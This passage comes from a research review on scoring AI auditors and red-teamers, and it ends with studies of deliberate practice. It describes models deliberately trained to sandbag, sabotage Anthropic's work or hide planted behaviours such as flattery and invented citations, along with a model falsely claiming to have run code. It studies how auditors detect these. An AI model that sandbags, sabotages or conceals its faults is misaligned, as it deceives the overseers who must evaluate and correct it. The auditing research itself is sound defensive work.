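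A tally like this ignores how confident the team was. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, takes confidence into account:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the model was sandbagging and 0 if it was not. Lower is better. From the table, the blue team's score was 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second. It improved, but anyone who had answered 50 per cent for every model would have scored 0.25.

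That comparison is a little unfair to the blue team. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90 per cent to every sandbagger and at most 50 per cent to every clean model, so Taylor and colleagues think it probably exaggerated its probabilities. The Brier score would suit training better, because players get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

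The blue team's result also depends on how hard the red team tried. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, a blue team with 40 person-hours caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and flagged no clean model. The two blue teams shared only one member, so it is impossible to tell how much of the decline came from harder models and how much from different people.

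### A game with one human auditor

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game with five models. Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting files or breaking code, and added two clean models. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, was the only judge and had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

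Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each clean model. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about one time in 32. The automated agent's summary report and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it when summarising thousands of them. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts that had scored highest for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

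The task was easier than Taylor and colleagues' game because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The saboteurs also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more chances to catch them. But the clean models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made them easier to mistake for saboteurs.

The game had only one participant, so it can't show whether Bowman is better than other auditors. But the format Treutlein and colleagues used would suit a comparison. Because the agent had done the testing beforehand, an organiser could give twenty people the same transcripts and the same two hours. This would measure how well people choose what to read and draw conclusions from it, but not how well they design tests.

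### AuditBench and the gap between evidence and verdict

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of cases. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. They found that, without this training, models trained on documents disclosed the behaviour in response to about half of the prompts designed to extract it.

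The auditor in their experiments was an AI agent that investigated one model at a time. It could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It then made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers compared 13 tool configurations and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each configuration.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, and gave the agent all the results. The technique brought no improvement when the agent had to write the openings itself. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed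 false leads.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap: a tool may produce good evidence without improving the agent's verdict. They give three explanations:

- Agents neglect useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it.
- Tools distract them. When agents read summaries from Petri, an automated testing program, they questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas taken from the summaries.
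- Agents misread the evidence. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but agents took it for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

People may make the same mistakes. Taylor and colleagues' blue team did not act on a probe that pointed to Cedar. If the gap exists among human auditors too, a course that only teaches them to operate more tools may not improve their verdicts. They may need practice deciding which evidence to believe.

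Sheshadri and colleagues report no scores for people on AuditBench. They used agents partly because games with human auditors depend on who is available, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which reran Anthropic's 2025 game with AI agents, adds that human auditors vary in skill and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. Variation in skill makes it harder to test tools, but a measure of human skill should capture it.

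The models are public, so researchers could test people on them. All 56 have a planted behaviour, so the researchers would first need to add clean models to detect false alarms. They would also have to limit the number of guesses or penalise wrong ones, because an auditor who lists ten common faults every time will sometimes be right.

Exercise designers should also check that the faults are noticeable. If a fault hardly ever appears, an auditor who reports nothing may have done good work and still lose a mark. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their 56 models in 50 scenarios, and all showed their planted behaviour more often than the unmodified model. They also released a second set of smaller versions based on a different model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, 2026) used criteria fixed in advance to screen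 models from this second set for how clearly they displayed their documented behaviour, and worked with seven.

### Scoring one auditor

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an auditor examines ten flawed models and ten clean ones, and flags eight of the flawed and three of the clean. Counting only the eight hits would be a mistake, because an auditor who flags everything gets ten. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines hits and false alarms into a measure of sensitivity:

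d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of flawed models that the auditor flags, and F is the share of clean models. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For this auditor

d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.3) = 0.842 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.37

A d′ of 0 means the auditor flags clean models as often as flawed ones. The formula assumes that the auditor's levels of suspicion form two bell curves of equal width, one for flawed models and one for clean ones, and d′ is the distance between their centres. The formula needs a small correction when the share of flawed or clean models flagged is 0 or 1, which often happens when there are few cases.

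Sensitivity is useful in training because it measures how well someone can tell flawed models from clean ones, separately from how readily they flag a model. Suppose a second auditor flags six of the flawed models and one of the clean ones. Both auditors are right about 15 of the 20 models, and their sensitivities are similar, at 1.37 and 1.53, but the second flags models less readily. If missing a flaw is worse than a false alarm, a teacher might tell the second auditor to flag models on weaker evidence. An auditor with low sensitivity might need different training.

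However, ten cases of each kind are too few to rank people. If an auditor scores eight hits out of ten, the 95 per cent interval for the true hit rate, by Wilson's method, is about 49 to 94 per cent. For three false alarms out of ten, the interval is 11 to 60 per cent. Together these results put d′ between roughly 0.2 and 2.6, which is nearly the whole range from useless to excellent. With 100 models of each kind and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 1.0 to 1.75.

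An organiser would need to show two auditors about 60 flawed and 60 clean models each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one whole point of d′ between them. Taylor and colleagues' first phase allowed 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, 120 models would take one person about two years of full-time work. At Bowman's pace of five models in two hours, the same 120 would take 48 hours. Short cases with evidence prepared in advance are therefore probably the practical way to measure individuals, with a few long investigations kept for feedback on the rest of the job.

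### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults can leave traces that natural faults do not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained for a narrow purpose. An AI agent that compared a model's internal activity before and after this training, even on unrelated text, could often work out what the training was about. It did much better than agents that only questioned the model. The paper argues that ordinary training, which mixes many kinds of data, would leave much weaker traces. An auditor who learned to look for these traces could therefore score very well in exercises but have no comparable advantage on a real model.

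Organisers can make this trick less useful. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training data. Taylor and colleagues trained odd habits into clean models, partly so that the blue team could not win just by noticing that somebody had altered a model. They also forbade the blue team from working out which original model each one came from. AuditBench plants the behaviours in different ways, and the agent's success rate varied widely between them. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. A person's rank should at least hold across these types before anyone relies on it.

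No one knows whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag directly, so the models did not need to reason about when to do it. A real sandbagger might be easier to catch because its reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. But a single worked solution was enough to bring out the trained models' hidden ability, and a real sandbagger might resist that. For ranking people, average difficulty matters less than whether those who find planted faults also find natural ones, which none of the studies described here tested.

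Organisers could give auditors models with documented natural faults alongside the planted cases and see whether the same people do well on both. Kane and colleagues worked with two such models, a Google model that expresses apparent distress after several exchanges and a version of the Chinese model Qwen that claims to have run computer code when it cannot. A large automated search had found prompts that trigger Qwen's false claims, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. The answer key for natural faults would be less complete than for planted ones, because a search may miss some faults.

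### Leaks, access and teamwork

Exams need private cases because auditors can learn the answers to published ones. Sheshadri and colleagues published their list of behaviours, and Taylor and colleagues released their models, so an auditor who has read the papers has seen the answers. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* also points readers to a public app where they can try to spot sandbagging. These materials are still fine for practice.

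New cases take fairly little effort to make. AuditBench generates its training material automatically, with 3,000 example conversations for each behaviour planted that way, and its whole procedure is public. AI agents could also try out new cases before any person sees them, since an agent can start afresh each time. Using only chat, the AuditBench agent found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but the tendency to defer to users in only 17. An organiser could use such figures to assemble two exams of similar difficulty, one to give before a course and one after. This would work only if people and agents find the same cases hard. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agests* warns that agents sometimes struggle where people would not, such as in keeping track of a long investigation.

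Access is a more serious problem, because it can determine the result regardless of the auditor's skill. Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models, with one flawed and one clean model in each pair. The flaw appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks produced the bad behaviour equally often in the flawed and clean models, so an auditor limited to those attacks would have a d′ of about 0. Kane and colleagues could tell the flawed models from the clean ones by training a small share of each model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on examples of the suspected fault. The flawed models learned it faster. According to the AI Security Institute, outside evaluators often don't get the access that the more promising methods require.

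The obvious remedy is to compare only people with the same access. Skill still matters when access is equal. In Kane and colleagues' models, an auditor with only a chat window could find the fault if they thought to tell the model that nobody was checking its answers. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had the access it needed to catch Oak in the second phase, but missed it because of how it spent its time. To measure how much access contributes, an organiser could give more access to a randomly chosen half of the auditors and give both halves cases of equal difficulty.

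Most results so far are also for whole teams. If a team of four finds a fault, one member may have done all the important work, or two may have had to combine their knowledge. The blue team in the sandbagging game divided the work by method, with one person leading on transcripts and prompts, another on probes and another on training, so its verdicts are a poor measure of any one member. An easy improvement would be for each member to privately write down a probability for every model, and the main reason for it, before the team discusses its conclusions. The organisers could then score each person as well as the team, and see whether the discussion brought the team closer to the truth or led someone to abandon the right answer.

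## Field studies and practitioners' own accounts

When an organiser plants a fault in a model, the organiser decides what testers should find. After a product is released, users' conversations show what a good tester should have tried. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared testing with user behaviour for chatbots that 87 university educators built during an online course about AI.

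### What the educators tried and what users tried

The educators wrote instructions for chatbots such as tutors and syllabus assistants, and could test them by chatting. They built 214 chatbots, and 36 reached students, instructors or staff. The platform kept every conversation, for a total of 17,407 messages over a year and a half. The researchers could therefore see what each builder had tried and what users later did with the same bot.

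A language model labelled the messages. It separated desired use from adversarial use and sorted the adversarial messages by intent: seeking answers, getting the bot to ghostwrite, probing its boundaries, trying to jailbreak it (make it drop its restrictions), and evading detection. The researchers then counted pairs of one bot and one intent. If ten students ask the same tutor for the answers, that is one pair. If U is the set of pairs that users brought and T is the set that builders had already tried,

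coverage = (number of pairs in both T and U) / (number of pairs in U)

Coverage was 91 per cent for desired use but only 26 per cent (6 of 23 pairs) for adversarial use. Four of those six pairs were boundary probes, and the other two appear to have been attempts to get answers. If so, the builders had tried none of the ghostwriting, jailbreaking or evasion that users later tried.

The gap mattered particularly for answer dumping, in which a bot hands over the solution. This made up 38 per cent of the failures in users' conversations but only 4 per cent of those in builders' tests. In 92 per cent of the cases with users, educators had already instructed the bot not to give direct answers, but most had not checked whether it complied. Xiao and colleagues suggest that teachers who test their own bots naturally act like cooperative students rather than students looking for a shortcut.

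### Later use as a criterion for skill

Later use is a promising criterion because it happens outside the test and the tester doesn't choose it. It also shows testers what they missed, which they seldom learn otherwise. For example, a builder who never asked a bot for the answers can see that eight students did.

The amount of testing was much less informative. Bots whose builders had held more test conversations did not fail less often with users (rank correlation 0.05). With only 36 bots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, and builders may have spent more time on the bots that gave them trouble. Still, the result is a reason not to treat hours or numbers of tests as a substitute for quality.

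Coverage can't yet rank individual testers. Users brought 23 adversarial pairs to 14 bots, fewer than two per bot, so a typical builder could score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Even for the whole group, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 13 to 46 per cent, assuming the pairs are independent. Two equally good testers will also get different scores if one has more mischievous users.

The measure counts what testers try, whether or not they notice what happens. A builder who asked for the answers, got them and saw no problem has still covered that pair. A full score is also easy to reach. Xiao and colleagues sensibly recommend that teachers hold one test conversation for each of the five adversarial categories, but a tester would score 100 per cent just by working through that list.

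Rare failures have little effect on the result, just as in a short red-teaming exercise. If a failure occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, there is a 9 per cent chance that the users' 902 conversations contain it. Every pair also counts the same, however severe the failure. An organiser could weight the pairs by severity, but this would not help with a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

Xiao and colleagues had complete transcripts, so they did not depend on complaints to find failures. An organisation that copied the method but relied on users' reports would miss most of the cases in which users got what they wanted, since a student with a ghostwritten essay has no reason to complain. Even complete transcripts don't show what users did with the answers after the conversation ended.

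Feedback from later use would normally arrive months after the test. Trainers could shorten the wait by having trainees test a copy of a bot whose later use is already on record. They could then calculate each trainee's coverage the same afternoon.

### How the brief changes the result

The educators chose for themselves what to test, but red-teamers usually work from a brief. If the brief affects what they find, a raw score reflects the brief as well as their skill. Feffer and colleagues present a review of past exercises and a set of simulations, which support different conclusions on this question.

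The briefs in the review range from one sentence to more than 500 words. Those for people usually begin with an objective and may suggest topics or strategies, while those for AI agents usually begin by assigning a role. But the exercises also differed in their targets, participants and time limits, and many published reports leave out the instructions. The review therefore can't show that a different brief would have led the same people to different findings.

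Feffer and colleagues based their simulations on five real briefs for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each brief in nine versions, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, for a total of 45. The same model then carried out the attacks as the only attacker. The table shows the attack success rates across all five target models.

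| Property of the brief | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm: low, medium, high | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples: with, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definition of harm: with, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The evidence is strongest for the kind of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers varied these deliberately. Whether a brief had examples or a definition depended on which of the five originals it came from. Briefs with examples may also have differed in tone or structure, and five originals are too few to separate these influences, even with many attacks.

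The effect of a more detailed brief varied by type of harm. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the brief became more specific. For psychological harm, the success rate fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7. One possible reason is that naming a notorious danger, such as making the poison ricin, triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids.

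The kind of harm affected an attacker's odds of success nearly as much as the target model did. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied those odds by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. For an attacker with a 17 per cent chance of success, the first change would raise that chance to about 20 per cent and the second to about 21 per cent.

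No people took part in the simulations. Psychologists have long known that the wording of a problem can change people's decisions, so an effect on human red-teamers is plausible, but it could be larger or smaller than in the simulations. People can ask the organiser what a brief means, and some will ignore the brief. If the effect of examples carried over in full, two equally skilled testers could succeed 22 and 14 per cent of the time.

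A simple model shows what an organiser would have to separate:

score = average + tester + brief + (tester × brief) + chance

The "brief" term raises or lowers everyone's score by the same amount, so giving all testers the same brief removes it from a comparison. The "tester × brief" term is harder to deal with, and it is large if some testers do best with detailed instructions and others do best choosing their own approach. The ranking under one brief may then not hold under another. To estimate this term, an organiser would have each tester work under several briefs, in random order, on targets of similar difficulty.

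A shared brief also limits what the exercise can measure because, as Feffer and colleagues argue, the range of risks it covers is mostly chosen in the design rather than discovered during the exercise.

### What red-teamers count as good work

Interviews can reveal what practitioners value that scores don't measure. The earliest large set is in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). The researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They started with the people most active in online discussions of how to break language models, then asked them to suggest others. Participants included research scientists, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers asked them to demonstrate attacks live, and used the transcripts to build a general account of the activity.

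Inie and colleagues describe red-teaming as manual, non-malicious work to find a model's limits, which depends on a community and requires an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work. Many participants did it out of curiosity or for fun. Most had no structured way of recording their prompts or results, though many thought they should have one. There were no shared metrics or standards either, so the field began without a record of who was good at the work. This has partly changed, since programs now carry out many attacks and most research papers report a success rate.

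Practitioners had more definite criteria by the time of *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for people who had published collections of attack prompts or used them in research, starting with the most downloaded and cited work. They invited 76 and interviewed 22, for 40 to 60 minutes each, then sorted the answers into themes. All 22 had computer science backgrounds, but fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is a better guide to what researchers value than to what a company's testers do.

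Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They valued a high attack success rate, but because many successful prompts differ by only a few words, they also valued diversity and coverage of the space. Some also valued efficiency, since large experiments are expensive. The other two treated it as recognising harmful content and judged results against labelled answers.

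Attack counts measure only part of this because rewordings of a single trick can count as separate successes, as in the contests. Coverage is harder to score because nobody can list all possible prompts. The educators' study could calculate coverage only because users supplied a finite list of things to cover.

Interviewees also doubted whether some results should count as successes. Some attacks worked once and then failed, and some replies began with a refusal but went on to give harmful information. One interviewee pointed out that a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with useless fiction. Two were unsure whether reproducing a pop song's lyrics counted as a copyright violation. One of the two had also removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench benchmark because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. Decisions like these can change how many successes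 a tester is credited with, even when the tester's work is the same.

Severity depends on who is harmed, which a count also leaves out. One of Inie and colleagues' participants saw little harm in a private chatbot being rude to the person who had provoked it, but was much more worried about a public bot that attackers could trick into insulting other people.

*A starter guide for model evaluations*, an undated introduction for newcomers, sets out a different ideal for evaluators, in which they keep alternative explanations in mind, design experiments to rule them out, and look for ways a popular benchmark might be measuring the wrong thing. An evaluator's best work may be to show that an alarming result was a mistake, which would reduce the number of failures on record.

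The guide also recommends developing a "feeling for the model", an intuition for how it will react to different prompts. Its writers often found this knowledge hard to formalise or to pass on to people with a different level of experience. A trainer might still be able to measure it by asking people to predict a model's responses to 50 new prompts, then running the prompts and marking the predictions.

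A tester's record also depends on the employer. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming, more than half of whom had done it for less than a year. They found that organisational resistance and inertia hindered red-teaming, and that some subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. A good red-teamer whose company never studies its users may therefore find fewer risks than a mediocre one whose company does.

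These interviews do not show that people who meet the criteria perform better, because the researchers asked practitioners about their work and did not test their skill. Practitioners may be right that diversity and coverage matter, but researchers would still have to check whether testers who score well on them find more of the problems that later turn up in use.

### Whether one scale would mislead

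The variety of these criteria supports a serious objection to any general measure, which is that red-teaming consists of several different crafts. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, the purpose is to find out, as a team, what people did or failed to do that could make a system fail in real conditions, rather than to collect clever "gotcha" flags. Technical testers look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in the field of use for effects on the people concerned. The work runs through seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, the most valuable finding may be that the problem doesn't need AI at all, which an attack score would not measure.

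Some of the knowledge red-teamers need has little to do with computers, and someone who excels at testing for one kind of harm may lack the knowledge to test for another. The twenty participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* had attended Korean universities outside Seoul, whose graduates often face prejudice. They used their experience of discrimination to devise ways of drawing out the same prejudice from language models. The paper also cites research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Similarly, one person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues thought that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

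If one scale combines such different skills, the ranking depends on the weights the organiser chooses. Suppose one person finds 80 per cent of the chemical dangers in a set of models and 40 per cent of the biases, and another finds 50 and 60 per cent. With equal weights, the first person leads by 60 to 55. If bias counts double, the second leads by 57 to 53.

A single scale could also harm the field. Trainees would practise whatever raised their scores, and employers would hire the highest scorers. A team of the top five might all have the same strengths, and would probably miss things that a more varied team would find.

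But this argument applies only to a single total score. A sprinter and a marathon runner each have a time, and neither needs a score for running in general. Red-teamers and evaluators could likewise have separate scores for eliciting dangerous chemical information, finding bias against a particular group, or telling a sandbagging model from a weak one. Employers could then choose people whose strengths complement each other. Trainees would benefit even more, because they could see from a low score which task to practise.

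Separate scales cost more. Each needs its own cases, judges and participants, and some specialities may have too few practitioners for a meaningful comparison. The sensible number of scales depends on how far the skills go together. Researchers could estimate this by giving the same people tasks from two specialities and correlating the scores. They would have to allow for unreliable tests, which make skills look more separate than they are:

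observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.4. Someone who doesn't correct for this unreliability might conclude that two closely related skills are barely related.

What counts as superior performance may also change. *A starter guide for model evaluations* favours generalists for now, because many questions in the field are still simple, but expects people to specialise as it matures. Some contributions, such as persuading a company to drop a bad idea, may never suit a numerical scale, but experts could still review them case by case.

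### Conducting a test safely

Testers in every speciality must avoid causing the harm they are looking for. In 2026 AI developers disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations. Case reports like these show that such accidents happen, but not how common they are. They are also a poor basis for judging individuals, because a wrong setting may be the fault of the tester, whoever built the test environment, or the procedures they both followed.

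Attack scores don't measure whether testers check that a target is part of the exercise, and may even reward those who don't. If scores depend only on whether an attack worked, breaking into the wrong organisation's system counts as a success. Checking also takes time, so a careful tester may finish with fewer successes than a careless one.

Safe conduct starts with knowing what is off limits. Feffer and colleagues found that briefs for human testers often state what the testers must not do, whereas some briefs for AI agents tell the agents to disregard ethical constraints. For their own study, they asked several companies for permission to attack the companies' closed models and left those models alone when they got no reply. A participant in Inie and colleagues' study noticed that a website for generating children's stories was open to attack. He explained the weakness to the people who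 had shown him the site but did not try the attack himself. He would score nothing for this on a count of attacks, although he had found a real flaw.

Organisers also have duties towards the testers, who may have to read a lot of disturbing material. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, excluded seven people and gave them information about counselling.

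Safe conduct should probably be a requirement rather than a component of a total score, so that extra successes can't make up for a dangerous mistake. Driving examiners, for example, fail a candidate who nearly hits a pedestrian, even if the candidate parks well.

A clean record is weak evidence of safe habits because accidents are rare. If a tester has completed 20 exercises without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent per exercise, at 95 per cent confidence. An examiner could learn more by planting a hazard. For example, the examiner could list a dummy target in the brief that lies outside the permitted range and see whether the tester notices before attacking it. The tester would get the result at once, and a mistake would hurt nobody.

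## Correlational studies of deliberate practice

None of the studies of AI testers described so far relates people's skill to how they trained. Psychologists have studied this relationship in musicians, chess players and athletes since the early 1990s, usually by asking people how many hours they have practised and checking whether those with more hours perform better. The results depend heavily on how well they could measure performance.

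### The Berlin violinists

For their 1993 study, Ericsson and colleagues asked professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin to name violin students who might become international soloists. Ten of the 14 nominees took part. The researchers matched them by age and sex with ten good violinists from the same department and ten students from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and mostly trained teachers. Competition results supported the professors' judgement. The nominees averaged 2.9 successful entries, the good violinists 0.6 and the music education students 0.2.

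Each violinist estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the instrument. The researchers multiplied each estimate by the number of weeks in a year and added up the yearly totals. By age 18, the best violinists had practised for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. All three groups had started at about eight, so an earlier start doesn't explain the difference.

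The students also kept a diary for a week, which let the researchers check their estimates. Their estimates of practice in a typical week correlated at 0.74 with the hours in their diaries, but were 5.2 hours too high on average, apparently because students reported the practice they aspired to. The exaggeration was similar in all three groups, so it would not by itself create a difference between them. However, the diaries could test only estimates of current practice, and nobody could check a 23-year-old's memory of how much they practised at nine. This matters because the best and good groups each practised about 24 hours in the diary week, so the whole difference in their reported practice came from the years they had to recall.

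Ericsson and colleagues concluded that individual differences in ultimate performance "can largely be accounted for" by past and current practice, and that their explanation did not depend on a scarcity of innate talent. These conclusions are very broad for a study of 30 students, even with the other studies the paper reviewed.

### A repetition in Cleveland

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with three groups of 13 violinists. The best and good groups came from the Cleveland Institute of Music, and the less accomplished group from a neighbouring university. Macnamara and Maitra preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before looking at the data. The interviewers did not know which group a violinist belonged to, and the violinists did not know there were different groups. The Berlin paper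 mentions no such precautions, so its interviewers may have unconsciously encouraged the best students to give higher estimates.

The researchers asked separately about practice that a teacher had designed. The 1993 paper had described deliberate practice that way but had measured all solitary practice. The table shows the average hours by age 18.

| Group | Berlin: practice alone | Cleveland: practice alone | Cleveland: teacher-designed practice |
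|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

The less accomplished violinists had again practised much less than the others. The best violinists had practised slightly less than the good ones, but not significantly so in statistical terms. The effect size, a measure of how strongly practice hours differed between the groups, was 0.26, compared with 0.48 in Berlin. Teacher-designed practice did not separate the groups any better, with an effect size of 0.23.

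Averages also hide very large differences between individuals. One violinist in the "best" group reported 3,978 hours of practice by age 18, and one in the "good" group reported 21,268.

The Cleveland result is less decisive about the top two groups than it first appears. From the published statistics, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in practice runs from about 5,200 hours less for the best violinists to about 2,000 hours more. The Berlin interval runs from about 100 to 4,100 hours more. The intervals overlap, so chance may account for much of the disagreement. The Cleveland professors may also have been dividing students who were nearly equal in skill, which would leave little difference for practice to explain. The best group averaged 13.3 successful competition entries and the good group 8.7, a difference that was not significant either.

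### Practice and performance in 88 studies

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined the results of 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They counted any structured activity designed to improve performance as deliberate practice, whether or not a teacher had designed it. They later corrected some of their figures, and the table shows both versions. The corrected ones come from Hambrick and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

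| Field | Participants | Correlation, as published | Variance explained, as published | Variance explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,291 | 0.51 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 1,259 | 0.46 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 2,633 | 0.42 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 5,631 | 0.21 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 321 | 0.05 | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 11,135 | 0.35 | 12% | 14% |

Variance measures how widely scores are spread around their average. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other explains. For games, the correlation is 0.51, so practice explains 26 per cent of the variance in performance. If a researcher guessed the rating of every player in a chess club from their practice hours, instead of guessing the club average each time, the squared errors would shrink by 26 per cent and the typical error by about 14 per cent.

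Variance explained can make a relationship sound weaker than it is. If practice and skill both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.51, then of two randomly chosen players, the one who has practised more will be better about 67 per cent of the time. With the correlation for professions, the figure is 52 per cent, barely better than chance.

The 26 per cent figure measures how much of the variation in skill between players is associated with differences in practice, not how much of a player's skill comes from practice. If every violinist in a study had practised for 8,000 hours, practice would explain none of the variance in their playing, although none of them could have learned the violin without it. Hambrick and colleagues, who doubt that practice explains most of the differences between people, agree that training is necessary and can improve an individual enormously. They cite a student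 who could repeat about seven random digits at first and 79 after more than 200 hours of training.

The figure for professions comes from only seven correlations, in studies of computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. Judging by the published significance test, the true average correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.15 and 0.25. A strong average relationship in these studies is therefore unlikely, but the result is weak evidence about professions in general.

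Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald also found that practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in highly predictable activities, such as running, but only 4 per cent in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. The results also varied with how practice and performance were measured. Practice explained 20 per cent of the variance in studies based on interviews about past practice, but 5 per cent in studies based on logs kept at the time. It explained 26 per cent in studies that compared groups, such as amateurs and professionals, but 8 per cent in those that used standardised objective scores. These comparisons are between different studies, often in different fields, so they can't show that the method alone produced the gaps, but they are a reason to be cautious about the highest figures.

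### Which studies should count

Ericsson and Harwell replied in 2019 that the meta-analysis had mixed deliberate practice with many other activities. For one study of athletes, it had added hours of individual coaching to hours spent watching the sport on television. The total hides a difference that may well matter, since international athletes had received eight times as much individual coaching as state-level athletes, while state-level athletes had watched nearly twice as much of the sport on television.

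They reanalysed the same collection of studies and kept only those that met three criteria:

- The study measured reproducibly superior performance in a recognised field. This excluded course grades and coaches' ratings.
- The practice aimed to improve the performance that the researchers measured. This excluded the football referees, because most of their recorded practice had little to do with making accurate decisions.
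- People practised alone or under individual supervision. This excluded team training.

Ericsson and Harwell prefer objective results to opinions because researchers can compare running times across countries and decades, but cannot easily compare one judge's ratings with another's. A coach who rates players may also be deciding who plays in the next match. However, the reanalysis used both objective scores and membership of groups at different skill levels, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of measure.

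Ericsson and Harwell say that deliberate practice requires a teacher, and they expect an hour of practice to be more effective when a teacher has chosen the exercise for the individual student. But few studies recorded such practice, so in their reanalysis they also accepted purposeful practice, which doesn't require a teacher.

Only 14 correlations remained: five from games, five from sports, three from music and one from spelling competitions. None came from the professions. The average correlation was 0.54, which means that practice explained 29 per cent of the variance. Ericsson and Harwell then corrected for errors in measuring both practice and performance. They assumed a reliability of 0.6 for remembered hours and 0.8 for performance, which gives

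0.54² / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61

or 61 per cent. On this estimate practice explains most of the differences between performers, as the 1993 paper had claimed.

Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson changed both his definition of deliberate practice and his standard of evidence. In 1998 he wrote that the term covered training designed by a teacher "or the performers themselves", but in other papers he required a teacher. In 2014 he rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the meta-analysis, including his own studies of darts and spelling, which he had earlier cited as evidence for deliberate practice. In 2019 Ericsson and Harwell classified eight correlations as measuring deliberate practice, and seven of them came from studies that Ericsson had rejected in 2014. Hambrick and colleagues argue that nobody can test a theory if its author keeps changing, without explanation, which results count.

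The charge of inconsistency is well documented. It is a good reason to distrust Ericsson and Harwell's selection of studies, which they made after the results were known, but it doesn't show that their criteria are bad. A study of whether individual practice works should exclude hours spent watching television, regardless of what Ericsson wrote in 1998.

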